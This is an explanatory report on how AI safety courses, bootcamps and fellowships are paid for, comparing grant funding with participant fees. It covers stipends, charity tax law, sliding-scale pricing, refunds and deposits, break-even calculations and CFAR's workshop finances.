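# Charging for courses and training in AI safety

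## What is earned income, and how are AI safety courses usually paid for?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Short programmes bring people into the field: reading courses lasting a few weeks, bootcamps that teach engineering skills, and two- or three-month research fellowships under an experienced mentor. Most are free to participants because philanthropic grants fund them, though a few charge. Many fellowships also pay people to attend.

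### Five terms

*Field-building* is work that brings people into a field and trains them, such as leading a weekly reading group for newcomers. It does not include doing the field's research. Grantmakers often call much the same work capacity-building.

*Earned income* is money an organisation receives in exchange for a service. If a nonprofit sells forty places on a bootcamp at $500 each, the $20,000 is earned income. If a foundation gives it $20,000 so that the same forty people can attend free, that money is a grant, even though the teaching and the amount are the same. On Form 990, the annual return they file with the IRS and must make public, American charities have to report gifts and grants separately from what they earn through activities related to their purpose.

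A *participant fee* is a price paid by the person who takes the course, such as the engineer who pays that $500 herself. A *sponsor* is an employer, company or public body that pays for someone else's training, such as a ministry that buys places for five civil servants. This money is earned income too, because the ministry gets something specific in return. A foundation that supports the whole programme and leaves admissions to the organisers is making a grant.

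*Cross-subsidy* means using the surplus from one activity or group of payers to fund another. Suppose a place on a course costs $1,000 to provide and a ministry buys five places at $1,400 each. The extra $2,000 covers free places for two students.

### Free courses and paid fellowships

The best-known introductory courses are free. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, teaches AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity online, and charges nothing for any of its courses with live discussion groups. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two to three hours before each session, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. This makes the course more expensive to run than a reading list on a website, because somebody has to pay for the expert's time. BlueDot reports that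 it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million in total.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a similar course. In 2024, its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* was "free of charge" and took about five hours a week, with nine weeks of reading and small-group discussion followed by four weeks on a personal project. A later cohort ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, an invitation to political scientists from the center's Edson. For people who don't want to join a cohort, the center's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* points to a free, shorter version on Coursera, an online course platform.

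A course can also both receive a grant and charge learners. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education* records a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to develop a course on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The grant also covered free YouTube videos. The course was planned for release on Udemy, a marketplace where learners usually pay.

Research fellowships pay participants instead of charging them. They provide a *stipend* to live on during the training and usually cover compute, the rented computing time that experiments need. MATS, which runs mainly in Berkeley and London, places fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups. The AI Alignment Foundation runs a smaller remote fellowship with AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team. Pivotal runs a fellowship in London.

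| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 for compute; housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month for compute; housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical tracks, $8,000 on others; housing, meals, travel |
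| AI Alignment Foundation with AE Studio, from September 2026 | 8 weeks | $12,000 | Compute; travel and accommodation for a closing event |
| Pivotal, seventh cohort | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 | £2,000 accommodation and travel support; at least £2,500 for compute |

The AI Alignment Foundation's stipend comes to $1,500 a week. The new MATS stipend is 28% higher than the autumn one but slightly lower than the Foundation's. MATS also provides housing and meals, while remote fellows arrange their own.

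These programmes don't admit everyone who wants a place. The AI Alignment Foundation offered six places, and BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety take applications even for their introductory cohorts. A commercial course would ration places largely by price, but these programmes already select their participants, so a fee would add a second filter.

### What the funders are buying

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, funds much of this training. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), one of its staff explains why. She reports that her team of eleven gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and lists MATS and BlueDot among its biggest grantees. That total also covers conferences, shared offices, careers advice and university groups, so the amount spent on courses was smaller. New applicants can still seek funding. CSDE's *Coefficient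 Giving* (2026), a notice from a University of Washington research centre, advertises a rolling call for courses, fellowships, workshops and similar programmes for people at any career stage.

The grantmaker's case rests mainly on what she calls the multiplier effect. A person can spend a little time working directly on AI risk, or spend it persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the person's lifetime contribution. She notes that the argument depends on how good the direct work would have been and how easily talented people change course, and she offers evidence mainly on the second point.

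This is why places are free. The funder wants an additional researcher or policy adviser several years from now, and values that person far above a few hundred dollars in fees. A fee would fall on the very people the funder is trying to attract, who are closer to recruits than to customers. BlueDot says openly that it "runs a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and give some of them small grants afterwards.

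MATS likewise advertises that about 80% of its 446 past fellows now work directly in AI safety or security. Funders want figures like this, but this one doesn't show how many of these carefully chosen people would have entered the field without the program.

Another reason to pay stipends is that the people they are meant for have other offers. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the Coefficient Giving grantmaker that he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on safety internships instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that personal grants settled his doubts about whether moving into safety work was financially responsible. The grantmaker admits she picked these stories to make her point, but they show how money can matter to someone already keen on the work.

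A 2023 survey offers some evidence on whether training changes careers. Coefficient Giving's team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, for the four biggest influences on their career path. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. People most often named university groups (25%) and the careers service 80,000 Hours (20%). Six people named MATS, under its earlier name, and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the predecessor of BlueDot's courses.

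Those small counts should not weigh too heavily against courses, since the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were new. The 60% figure also calls for caution because, as *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges, the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations it was funding. This evidence supports field-building in general reasonably well, but the case for courses in particular depends more on alumni records and plausibility.

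### Two hopes and two fears

One reason to charge for a free course is to depend less on any single funder. A programme that relies on one funder's grants can lose most of its budget when that funder changes its mind, and MATS and BlueDot share a major funder.

Comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* show how a funder might start to change its mind. One commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability, and so would already put less into the earliest stages of training. Someone replied that many newcomers do useful work within a year, which would make even late recruits worth having. A funder who agreed with the first commenter would presumably cut introductory courses first. Any fee income would continue after that decision, though it can also disappear if people stop signing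 up.

Another commenter expected a great deal of new funding from donors connected with the AI company Anthropic, after which the field would be short of good people and projects rather than money. If that is right, the argument from independence is less urgent, though donors with more money could still change their minds.

Raddai (2020), summarising research at Cambridge, found that almost half of the charities studied charged the people they served, and that these charities generally had more income, from more varied sources, than the rest. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a large charity with a finance department finds it easier to send invoices. The finding suggests that charging is normal and that charities can survive it, but because it concerns charities in general, it is weak evidence about whether a free AI safety course would gain by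 charging.

The other hope is that charging shows whether people value the course. Free applications are easy to fill in, so an organiser with a thousand applicants may not know how many would miss the course if it ended. A $300 payment is some evidence that a participant values it, but willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have, and it doesn't measure what the funder wants to know. A participant might gladly pay for a certificate that helps her get a job unrelated to safety, while a future researcher who has only just heard of the subject might not pay at all.

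That second person is why people fear that fees will shrink the field. BlueDot aims its technical course partly at people early in their careers who don't yet know what the jobs are. If the course has a price, they have to decide what it is worth when they are least able to judge. The loss is also hard to measure, because organisers have no record of who saw the price and left.

Who pays for a course can also affect its curriculum. Participants who pay may want credentials and job skills, and employers may want skills their staff can use immediately. Either could pull teaching time away from long-term risks that no employer has asked about. When an organisation gradually moves away from its stated purpose and towards what its payers want, this is usually called *mission drift*. Grant-funded courses face this pressure too, since a programme that depends on Coefficient Giving has good reason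 to produce the kind of graduates Coefficient Giving likes. The case for having a grantmaker pay depends on its wishes being closer to the purpose of the course than a student's or an employer's would be, which is plausible for AI safety but not guaranteed.

### What charity law allows

Charity law in the United States and the UK lets a charity charge for its own teaching. According to the IRS's *Unrelated business income*, a tax-exempt organisation pays no tax on income from an activity substantially related to its educational or other exempt purpose, even if the activity is a business. *Annex iv*, guidance from the UK tax authority HMRC, classes a school's or college's course fees as "primary purpose trading", and the profits are exempt from tax if the charity spends them on its charitable purposes.

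The tax exemption covers the teaching that the charity exists to do. The IRS's *Publication 598* states that spending the proceeds of an activity on the charity's mission does not by itself make the activity related to that mission. An AI safety charity that sold general office-software training to fund its safety course could therefore owe tax on the software classes. HMRC applies a similar rule but exempts small amounts of unrelated trading, up to a limit of at most £80,000 of turnover a year.

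In England and Wales, a charity that charges more than the poor can afford must also make provision for them that is more than "minimal or token", according to the Charity Commission's *Public benefit* (2013). "The poor" can include people of modest means. Reduced fees would count as provision, and trustees may take outside scholarships into account.

In at least one American case, a charity's prices affected its tax treatment. The law firm Hurwit & Associates describes a charity that existed to provide physical fitness for young people and ran a health club. The IRS classed the club as an unrelated business because its high membership fees discouraged young people from joining.

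## Which programmes charge participants, and how much?

Charity law allows AI safety organisations to charge for their teaching, but few do. The four best-documented programmes that charge are a rationality workshop, a research course in machine learning, a writing residency and a master's degree in AI ethics. Each has some connection with AI safety but, unlike BlueDot's technical course, none has it as its main subject.

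### Four prices

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit, teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making, and many of its alumni went into AI safety. In Algoverse's AI Research Program, students work in small teams to write a machine learning paper and submit it to a conference. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, runs Inkhaven, a month-long residency for bloggers at its Berkeley campus, Lighthaven. The University of Cambridge teaches a part-time master's degree for working people, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society.

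| Programme | What the fee buys | Length | Price | Discounts | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR workshop, 2026 | Classes, room and meals, four coaching calls afterwards | 4½ days | $1,900–4,900, by income | Lowest price for under-25s and people earning less than $75,000; scholarships | US charity |
| Algoverse research programme, spring and summer 2026 | Online research in a team of three or four, with a mentor and compute | 12 weeks | $3,325 | Scholarships | Not stated |
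| Inkhaven, April 2026 | Writing residency with feedback | 30 days | $2,000, plus housing from $1,500 | Financial aid | Part of a US charity |
| University of Cambridge MSt, 2025–27 | Master's degree | 22 months, part-time | £24,894 home, £37,332 overseas | Bursaries | University |

The prices cover different things. CFAR's price includes a bed and all meals from Wednesday evening to Monday morning, while Inkhaven bills housing separately. Algoverse students work from home, but Cambridge students who start in September 2027 will also pay an £85 application fee and cover their own travel, lodging and food for four week-long stays in the city, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*.

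Algoverse advertises its programme as costing "a fraction of other research programs", but whether it does depends on whether you compare total prices or prices per hour. Outside AI safety, Inspirit AI's *1:1 AI Research Program for High School Students* offers ten one-hour sessions for $2,500, or $250 an hour. Algoverse costs a third more in total, but a student who puts in the expected five to ten hours a week does 60 to 120 hours, at roughly $28 to $55 an hour. Those hours include the student's own work, and two or three teammates share the mentor, so the hourly prices overstate the difference in how much teaching each programme provides for the money.

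Landymore, in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, reports the same $3,325 fee for Algoverse, which charges it only for its main programme. Its AI Safety Fellowship is free to participants because philanthropic organisations pay for it.

### Who pays less

CFAR uses a *sliding scale*, a price that rises with the participant's income. People who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year pay $1,900, people who earn more than $175,000 pay $4,900, and everyone else pays something in between. CFAR doesn't specify how the price rises between those thresholds, but if it rises in a straight line, someone earning $125,000 pays $3,400. Each dependent raises the top threshold by $25,000, so a parent of two pays the full price only above $225,000.

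At the two thresholds, the fee comes to 2.5% and 2.8% of a year's income before tax. Below the lower threshold and above the upper one, the fee stops changing with income, so a 30-year-old earning $40,000 would pay nearly 5% and one earning $400,000 about 1.2%. CFAR sets aside scholarship money at every workshop for people who can't afford the lowest price. It says that many college students receive aid, as do people heading for high-impact careers in important fields, which presumably include AI safety research.

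CFAR gives the median age of its participants as 25. If people at new workshops are of similar ages, close to half could pay the lowest price under the age rule, whatever they earn.

Algoverse has one price and offers scholarships to "exceptional applicants who cannot afford the program fee". Read literally, this means that students who need a scholarship must meet a higher standard than those who can pay. Its founder says the programme has helped talented students from countries including Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. Around half of Inkhaven's first cohort received some financial aid, which suggests that the advertised price was well above what many suitable writers could afford.

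Cambridge charges overseas students 50% more than home students, whatever they earn. A civil servant from Kenya could therefore pay more than a London banker, unless a bursary or an employer makes up the difference.

Despite these prices, the University of Cambridge receives about four applications for every place and plans for around 65 students in the 2027 intake. At 2025 fees, a cohort that size would owe £1.6 million to £2.4 million before bursaries, depending on how many students came from overseas. An AI safety nonprofit would be rash to expect similar demand, because these students are buying a degree from one of the world's best-known universities, and safety is only one of seven topics listed for one of the four taught modules.

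### Why charge when other fellowships pay?

Inkhaven's organisers had to answer this question in public because they were recruiting in a community familiar with MATS and other fellowships that pay stipends. When Lightcone announced the first residency in *The Inkhaven Residency*, a commenter worried that only writers who were already financially stable could attend. The commenter added that startup incubators that charge founders are much worse than those that invest in them in exchange for equity.

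The organiser accepted that a fee selects slightly for wealth, but thought it gave more direct feedback than paying people to attend, because the person who pays is also the person who uses the service. A colleague helping with the event preferred to compare it to a meditation retreat or an athletic conditioning programme, which often charge partly to make sure that people are committed. The colleague also doubted that the incubator model would work, since many likely applicants had technology careers and could already earn as much as a very successful blogger.

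The comparison with incubators fits AI safety fellowships better than it fits blogging. An incubator pays founders because it gains if their companies succeed. A grantmaker that funds MATS gains in a similar way, though its return is research rather than money. A course that people take mainly for their own benefit is more like a retreat.

CFAR makes that kind of argument for its workshop. It says most participants feel that the skills pay for themselves within a year, though this is CFAR's own account of their views. It also says that a fairly high price lets it subsidise workshop participants who need financial aid. CFAR asks people to see the fee partly as a donation, though they can't deduct it from their taxes as one.

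Algoverse's founder compares its tuition to that of a master's degree on a smaller scale, because students get mentorship, advice and compute. He argues that many of them, especially high-school students and undergraduates at less prestigious universities, have no realistic way into a university lab. A fee-charging programme could well widen access for students who would otherwise have no mentor, but it does less for those who can't afford the fee and don't win a scholarship.

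Fees did not cover the full cost of Inkhaven's first cohort, in November 2025. Lightcone charged residents $2,000 to $4,000 each, although about half needed aid, and raised about $75,000 in sponsorship, or around $1,800 per resident. It estimates that the month still had a net cost of about $50,000, mainly because it could have rented the campus to someone else. An organisation that doesn't own a venue would have to pay much of that cost directly.

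Sponsorship could also pay for individual places. The commenter who had raised the objection thought Manifund, a charitable funding platform, would happily pay $5,000 or more each for one to three residents who wanted to write about subjects such as AI safety funding. Lightcone then added a question to its application form asking whether it could show the application to potential sponsors. Companies can also buy publicity. For example, Inkhaven named WordPress.com as the sponsor of a public fair during the April 2026 residency.

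### Who carries the risk

The simplest arrangement, used by Algoverse and Inkhaven, is a fixed price with scholarships that lower it for some people. If too few people pay in full, the organiser has to cut scholarships or find the money elsewhere. Participants pay before they know what the course is like, so they risk being disappointed.

A refund can move that risk back to the organiser. CFAR offers a refund to any participant who is not satisfied after the workshop. Neuromatch, which teaches computational neuroscience online, has a much stricter *Course Refund Policy*, with generally no refunds after the date when it matches students with each other. It explains that students learn largely from their peers, so it wants them to stay once they have registered. The same reasoning applies well to AI safety courses with small discussion groups, where one person's departure affects everyone else.

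With a sliding scale, the organiser can fill every place and still not know how much money will come in. CFAR's workshops currently have about 25 participants. A workshop brings in $77,500 if ten of them pay the top price and fifteen the lowest, and $92,500 if those numbers are reversed. Participants with low incomes pay less, but the organiser depends on enough well-paid people attending.

Neuromatch also adjusts its fees for the cost of living and offers discounts and waivers to people who still can't afford them. An AI safety course that recruited worldwide would probably need to do the same, because CFAR's lowest price would be a far larger share of a typical salary in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

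Some organisers let people choose what to pay. Ragdale, an artists' residency, says in *For Applicants* that hosting an artist costs about $250 a day, or $4,500 for the full 18 days. It lets artists set their own fee without applying for aid, though it suggests a daily rate and encourages those who can afford more to make a gift. If an artist paid $50 a day for the full stay, Ragdale would have to find the other $3,600 elsewhere.

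Pay-what-you-want pricing puts nearly all the financial risk on the organiser. Ragdale's experience applies only partly to AI safety, because artists applying for a room and time to work have a fair idea of what these are worth. Newcomers to AI safety are less able to judge what a course is worth, so an organiser trying this pricing might do better to ask for payment at the end of the course.

A refundable deposit is meant to discourage people from dropping out, and the organiser hopes to give it back. Participants pay before the course starts and get their money back if they attend or finish. If 100 people pay $200 each and 85 of them finish, the organiser keeps $3,000, which is unlikely to pay for much teaching. A deposit can also deter people who don't have $200 to spare, even if they expect to get it back.

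Inkhaven has a harsher rule. *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* explains that organisers ask residents to leave if they miss a day's post. They don't refund the fee. All 41 residents in the first cohort completed the month, counting a blogger who deliberately broke the rules on the last day with a post of about 300 words, below the 500-word minimum. The fee shouldn't get much credit for this, because residents had applied specifically to write every day, were surrounded by others doing the same, and would have had to leave if they stopped.

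An *income-share agreement* postpones payment until after the course. A student might pay nothing during the course, then owe 5% of their salary for two years, but only if they earn more than $60,000. The organiser has to pay for the teaching upfront and may never recover the cost from graduates who earn little. Graduates who earn a lot may pay more than under a fixed fee, unless the agreement has a cap.

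In AI safety, such an agreement would create an awkward incentive, because the organiser would earn the most from a graduate who went to a trading firm and perhaps nothing from one who took a modest salary at a small safety charity. None of the four programmes advertises one. The idea has some appeal, though. Inkhaven's organiser wrote that if blogging had a good equivalent of equity, Lightcone would have used that instead of a fee.

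### Have free programmes tried optional payments?

A search of free AI safety programmes, including BlueDot and AI Safety Camp (a part-time online programme in which newcomers join research teams), found no examples of optional payments or deposits. Organisers may have tried these without writing about it, but there are no published results showing how many participants would pay voluntarily, how much they would give or whether a deposit would keep them in the course.

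### How small the fee-charging part is

Nobody seems to have counted how many people pay for training in or around AI safety, but the known numbers are small. CFAR reports just over 1,000 alumni, roughly a tenth of BlueDot's total. Inkhaven's first cohort, at $2,000 to $4,000 per resident, brought in at most about $164,000 in fees. Algoverse doesn't advertise how many students join each session, but it scheduled seven sessions for spring and summer 2026, so it may well have more paying students than CFAR or Inkhaven.

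Participant fees bring in very little compared with grants. A CFAR workshop with 25 people would take in $122,500 if everyone paid the top price. More than 1,200 such workshops would be needed to match the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, though those grants also funded things other than courses.

Almost no programmes that mainly teach AI safety charge participants. The grant-funded Sincxpress course is one exception if learners pay for it on Udemy. Certificates in AI governance that employers buy for their staff are a separate market.

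## Can fees cover the cost of teaching?

CFAR says its workshop fees cover the workshops themselves plus about half of the organisation's operating expenses. Donations and grants pay for the other half, and most of that money comes from former participants.

The *direct cost* of a course is what the organiser would save by cancelling it, such as the venue, the food and the teaching assistants hired for the week. The *full cost* adds a share of what the organisation spends between courses, including permanent staff salaries, curriculum development and other overhead. The *margin*, fee revenue minus direct cost, is what is left to pay for overhead. A course can have a large margin and still lose money at full cost if the organisation runs it too rarely.

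Staff time is easy to overlook. CFAR's price includes coaching calls, which total 100 for a group of 25, and CFAR also interviews applicants, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. If salaried staff do this work, cancelling a workshop frees their time but saves no money, so their hours belong in overhead. If an organiser hired coaches by the hour, the calls would be a direct cost.

### The break-even formula

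An organisation that runs the same course several times a year can work out its result like this:

*yearly surplus = k(n·p − c) − F*

Here *k* is the number of courses a year, *n* the number of participants on each, *p* the average fee they actually pay, *c* the direct cost of one course and *F* the year's overhead. The margin on one course is *n·p* − *c*. The organisation breaks even when its margins add up to *F*, so it needs *F* ÷ (*n·p* − *c*) courses a year, rounded up.

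Suppose a workshop uses CFAR's price scale and has 25 participants. It has a direct cost of $50,000, and the organisation running it has an overhead of $500,000 a year. The cost figures are round numbers for illustration, not CFAR's accounts.

If everyone pays the lowest price, $1,900, a workshop brings in $47,500. That is $2,500 less than its direct cost, so each extra workshop adds to the loss. If everyone pays the highest price, $4,900, the revenue is $122,500 and seven workshops a year are enough to break even. If half pay each price, the average fee is $3,400, the revenue is $85,000 and the margin is $35,000. Fourteen workshops a year would leave the organisation $10,000 short, so it needs 15, or one every three and a half weeks.

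Few small organisations could keep that up, and raising the price is a poor substitute. The average fee would have to be $4,000 with ten workshops a year, or $6,000 with five, and the latter is well above CFAR's top price.

The half-and-half case is also rather optimistic. Close to half of a group might qualify for the lowest price by age alone, and the others won't all earn enough to pay the highest. If they paid $3,400 on average, the whole group would average $2,650. The margin would fall to $16,250, and breaking even would take 31 workshops.

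### Scholarships, empty places and refunds

Small changes in who pays greatly affect the margin, because most of the direct cost stays the same. Suppose $30,000 of the $50,000 is fixed and the rest is food, beds and materials at $800 per person. The table starts from the half-and-half case and changes one thing at a time.

| 25-place workshop, average fee $3,400 | Fee revenue | Direct cost | Margin | Workshops needed to break even |
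|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and attends | $85,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 | 15 |
| Two people get a full refund afterwards | $78,200 | $50,000 | $28,200 | 18 |
| Five places stay empty | $68,000 | $46,000 | $22,000 | 23 |
| Five people attend free | $68,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 | 28 |

Five full scholarships reduce revenue by a fifth but cut the margin almost in half. Five empty places reduce the margin slightly less, because the organiser saves on food. With five free places and five empty ones, the margin is only $5,000, and the organisation would need to run 100 workshops a year.

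A scholarship costs $800 if the place would otherwise have stayed empty, and $3,400 if it would have gone to someone paying the average fee. An organiser with unsold places a week before the start should therefore give them away, at least until applicants begin to wait for free places.

A refund costs the organiser more than an empty place, because the organiser has already housed and taught the participant. CFAR could lose up to $4,900 per participant through its refund offer.

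Empty places raise the cost per person of free programmes too. Carolina Oliveira, a former staff member of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, told Gaspar in an interview that 26 people came to a camp planned for 30. The camp cost about €40,000, or about €1,538 per person. If all 30 had come at the same total cost, it would have been about €1,333 each.

### What a place costs

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught technical safety skills in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, in full-day sessions on 14 Saturdays. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* puts the cost at A$18,880 for 21 participants, or A$899 each. Each additional participant would have cost only A$382 until the group needed another teaching assistant. On those figures, a class of ten would have cost nearly A$1,470 per person.

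A fee of A$900 would have covered TARA's bills but not its full cost. Local organisations provided both venues free, and volunteers organised the cohort. ARENA, a bootcamp that trains machine learning engineers for safety work, let TARA use its curriculum. TARA expects later cohorts to cost more because it would have to pay for some of the work volunteers did.

TARA is unusual among free AI safety programmes in taking a deposit. Each participant paid a bond of A$150, and the 19 who finished got A$165 each back. If the other two forfeited their bonds, the organisers kept A$15 in total, so the bonds contributed almost nothing to the cost of teaching.

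ML4Good's eight-day bootcamps cost about €30,000 on average for 20 people, or €1,500 per person. Oliveira told Gaspar that the cheapest cost €22,000. The largest expense is staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a chef. The next largest is the venue, which is very expensive in the UK and much cheaper in Brazil or Colombia.

ML4Good was running 12 bootcamps that year with two full-time employees. If employing them cost €150,000 a year (an illustrative figure) and the camp budgets didn't already include this, it would add €625 per participant and bring the full cost to €2,125. But permanent staff can lower the direct cost. Oliveira thought each camp had probably cost more when ML4Good organised them one at a time, before it had an established way of working.

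Selecting applicants also adds to the overhead. ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications for a camp, has people read all of them, and interviews about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each, or about ten hours of interviews to fill 20 places. A commercial bootcamp that took anyone who could pay would avoid most of this work, but it couldn't select for people who intend to work on AI safety.

ARENA is probably more expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 for the programme, which runs full-time for four to five weeks and pays for participants' travel and accommodation. One cohort had 33 participants, so each place cost about £7,450 if the grant paid for that cohort alone, and less if it also paid for others.

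Research fellowships such as MATS are beyond the reach of participant fees altogether, since a fee would only take back part of the stipend.

### Is an online course cheaper?

A self-paced online course costs almost nothing to give to one more person, but discussion groups need facilitators to lead them. In 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the online course that BlueDot grew out of. The group noted that thousands of people could use the public curriculum without any further work. But the live course had 28 facilitators for 168 participants, or one for every six.

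For the next round, EA Cambridge offered each facilitator an optional stipend of £800. If all of them accepted and the ratio of participants to facilitators stayed the same, facilitators would cost £133 per participant, whether the course had 168 participants or 16,800. EA Cambridge might have to pay each facilitator more on a larger course, because it already expected a shortage of facilitators who knew the subject well enough.

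Suppose an online course has an overhead of £100,000 and charges each learner £200. A self-paced version would break even with 500 learners. A version with facilitators, who cost £133 per learner, would keep £67 of each fee and need 1,500 learners. At a price of £100, the self-paced version would need 1,000 learners, while the facilitated version could never break even because it would lose £33 on each learner.

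This seems to favour the self-paced version, but readings that anyone can find free are hard to sell. When TARA asked its graduates how likely they would have been to finish ARENA's curriculum on their own, the average answer was 42%. People who have just enjoyed a course may exaggerate how much they needed it, but the answer suggests that much of what they valued was the timetable, the other participants and the help, which cost money to provide for each new group.

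Administrative work also grows with the number of participants unless software handles it. During one course, BlueDot participants made 1,052 requests to move to another discussion group, and staff had to handle 15% of them (about 158) by hand (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*).

Writing the software is an overhead cost, and it doesn't always save work. BlueDot also automated the removal of people who had stopped attending, but a bug sent some participants false notices that they were off the course. Staff then had to sort out the confusion.

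BlueDot considered charging for its courses in order to depend less on grants, but decided against an upfront fee. Its staff had asked people at what price the course would seem too cheap to be good, and at what price it would be too expensive to buy. Answers to the first question ranged from $10 to $500 and to the second from $85 to $2,000, so no single price would suit everyone. A fee of $85, low enough for the most reluctant buyer, would not even pay for facilitators at EA Cambridge's rate.

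Former participants said they would have paid much more than most applicants were willing to pay, but they hadn't known beforehand what the course was worth to them. Charging at the end might solve this, but Jones points out that people who have already taken the course have no direct incentive to pay.

BlueDot Impact's fundraising total is a poor basis for estimating its cost per participant. It has raised $71 million and trained 10,000 people, which works out to $7,100 each, but it may not have spent all of that money, and it has also awarded $12.6 million in grants, which are separate from its teaching.

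### Lighthaven's accounts

Lighthaven, the campus where Inkhaven takes place, covers most of its costs by renting space for conferences, training programmes and other events, mostly to other organisations. In 2025 it had revenue of about $3.2 million and expenses of about $3.6 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, and donations covered the difference.

Most of the gap comes from the cost of owning the building. Without $1 million in mortgage interest, Lighthaven would have had a surplus of about $600,000. Lightcone has also applied for an exemption from around $300,000 in property tax. If the application succeeds, the refund will reduce the 2025 gap to about $100,000.

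In 2024, Lightcone set prices for many organisations it already knew by asking each one for the most it would pay, estimating how much the event would add to Lightcone's own costs, and charging the midpoint. If an event added $20,000 to Lightcone's costs and was worth $40,000 to the organiser, the price was $30,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the added cost, so roughly a third of what they paid was margin that could go towards the mortgage and other fixed costs.

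The method depends on customers answering honestly, since an organiser who understates the value gets a lower price. Honest answers are plausible from organisations that work together for years, but less so from strangers buying places on a course.

Lightcone's events suggest that experience helps organizers cover their costs. LessOnline, its annual conference for bloggers and their readers, barely broke even in its first year, 2024, after what Lightcone calls some basic mistakes. The next year it made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 and took about half as much of the core team's time. A new course may likewise do worse financially in its first year than it would later.

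Even so, Lighthaven doesn't fund the rest of Lightcone. LessWrong and the organisation's other projects earn little and used about $1.7 million in donations in 2025. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from 2024, which brought the total it needed from donors to $3.1 million.

Lightcone Infrastructure expected to need about $2 million for 2026. It warned that with less than $1.4 million it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven, even though the venue nearly covers its own costs. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations.

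Some of Lighthaven's earned income is grant money passed on by another organisation. MATS, which depends heavily on grants, booked the campus for five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue.

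## What happened when the Center for Applied Rationality charged for workshops?

CFAR charged $3,900 for its workshops from 2012 to 2020, ran very few over the next five years, and began selling them again in November 2025. It says in its FAQ that fees pay for the workshops and about half of its operating expenses. Readers can check this claim because CFAR has told donors a good deal about its finances.

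### Profitable workshops, but too few of them

In December 2013, CFAR told potential donors that its workshops were "cash-flow positive" and that donations would not subsidise the people who attended. Instead, workshop income helped pay for CFAR's basic operations, which cost about $40,000 a month. Roughly three-quarters of that went on pay, even though the five salaried employees each earned only $3,500 a month before tax.

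CFAR couldn't yet run workshops often enough to cover all of this. It wanted donations to make up the difference and to pay for free programmes and cheaper courses that could reach more people.

In the comments on the appeal, readers argued about whether fee income is evidence of good teaching. One thought donations made it easier for bad teachers to stay in business, because people who know how to succeed seldom need charity. Another replied that self-help teachers who live on their fees have mostly shown that they are good at promoting themselves. That applies to CFAR too, since filling a workshop showed that it could sell places, but not how well it taught.

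In 2014 CFAR ran nine workshops, which brought in about $435,000 and cost about $210,000, not counting staff. The margin was about $225,000, or $25,000 per workshop. Basic operating expenses came to about $504,000 for the year, so the workshops paid for about 45% of them. At the same margin, CFAR would have needed 21 workshops to cover those expenses in full.

The average workshop brought in about $48,000, as much as twelve people paying full price. CFAR (2017) reported an average attendance of about 23. If the 2014 workshops were similar in size, participants paid around $2,100 each on average, a little over half the full price.

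Smaller events did little for CFAR's finances. Four short workshops on particular topics took in a total of $14,000 and cost $11,900, and a reunion for about 100 former participants lost $4,000. These figures exclude staff time. CFAR also helped run SPARC, a free summer programme for mathematically gifted high-school students. The technology companies Dropbox and Quixey paid for it together with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

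CFAR had appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Fast Company*, and it thought a better reputation would persuade employers to buy workshop places for their staff. It also reported some interest in training for technology companies.

The hope seems to have gone largely unfulfilled. Five years later, CFAR (2019) reported income only from grants and workshops, though employers may have paid for some workshop places. CFAR now says in its FAQ that the workshop probably isn't for people who want a traditional "corporate training seminar".

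So a small nonprofit could sell this kind of workshop at a good margin, at least while it paid its staff little. It was selling better thinking and habits, which participants could expect to use in their own lives and careers. An introductory course on AI risk offers buyers less personal benefit, so expecting the same margin would be optimistic.

### What it took to sell a place

The $25,000 margin doesn't include the time CFAR staff spent finding participants and persuading them to pay. In a 2016 proposal to Open Philanthropy, CFAR wrote that without a grant it would concentrate on running more workshops, with "significant executive time spent selling workshop seats".

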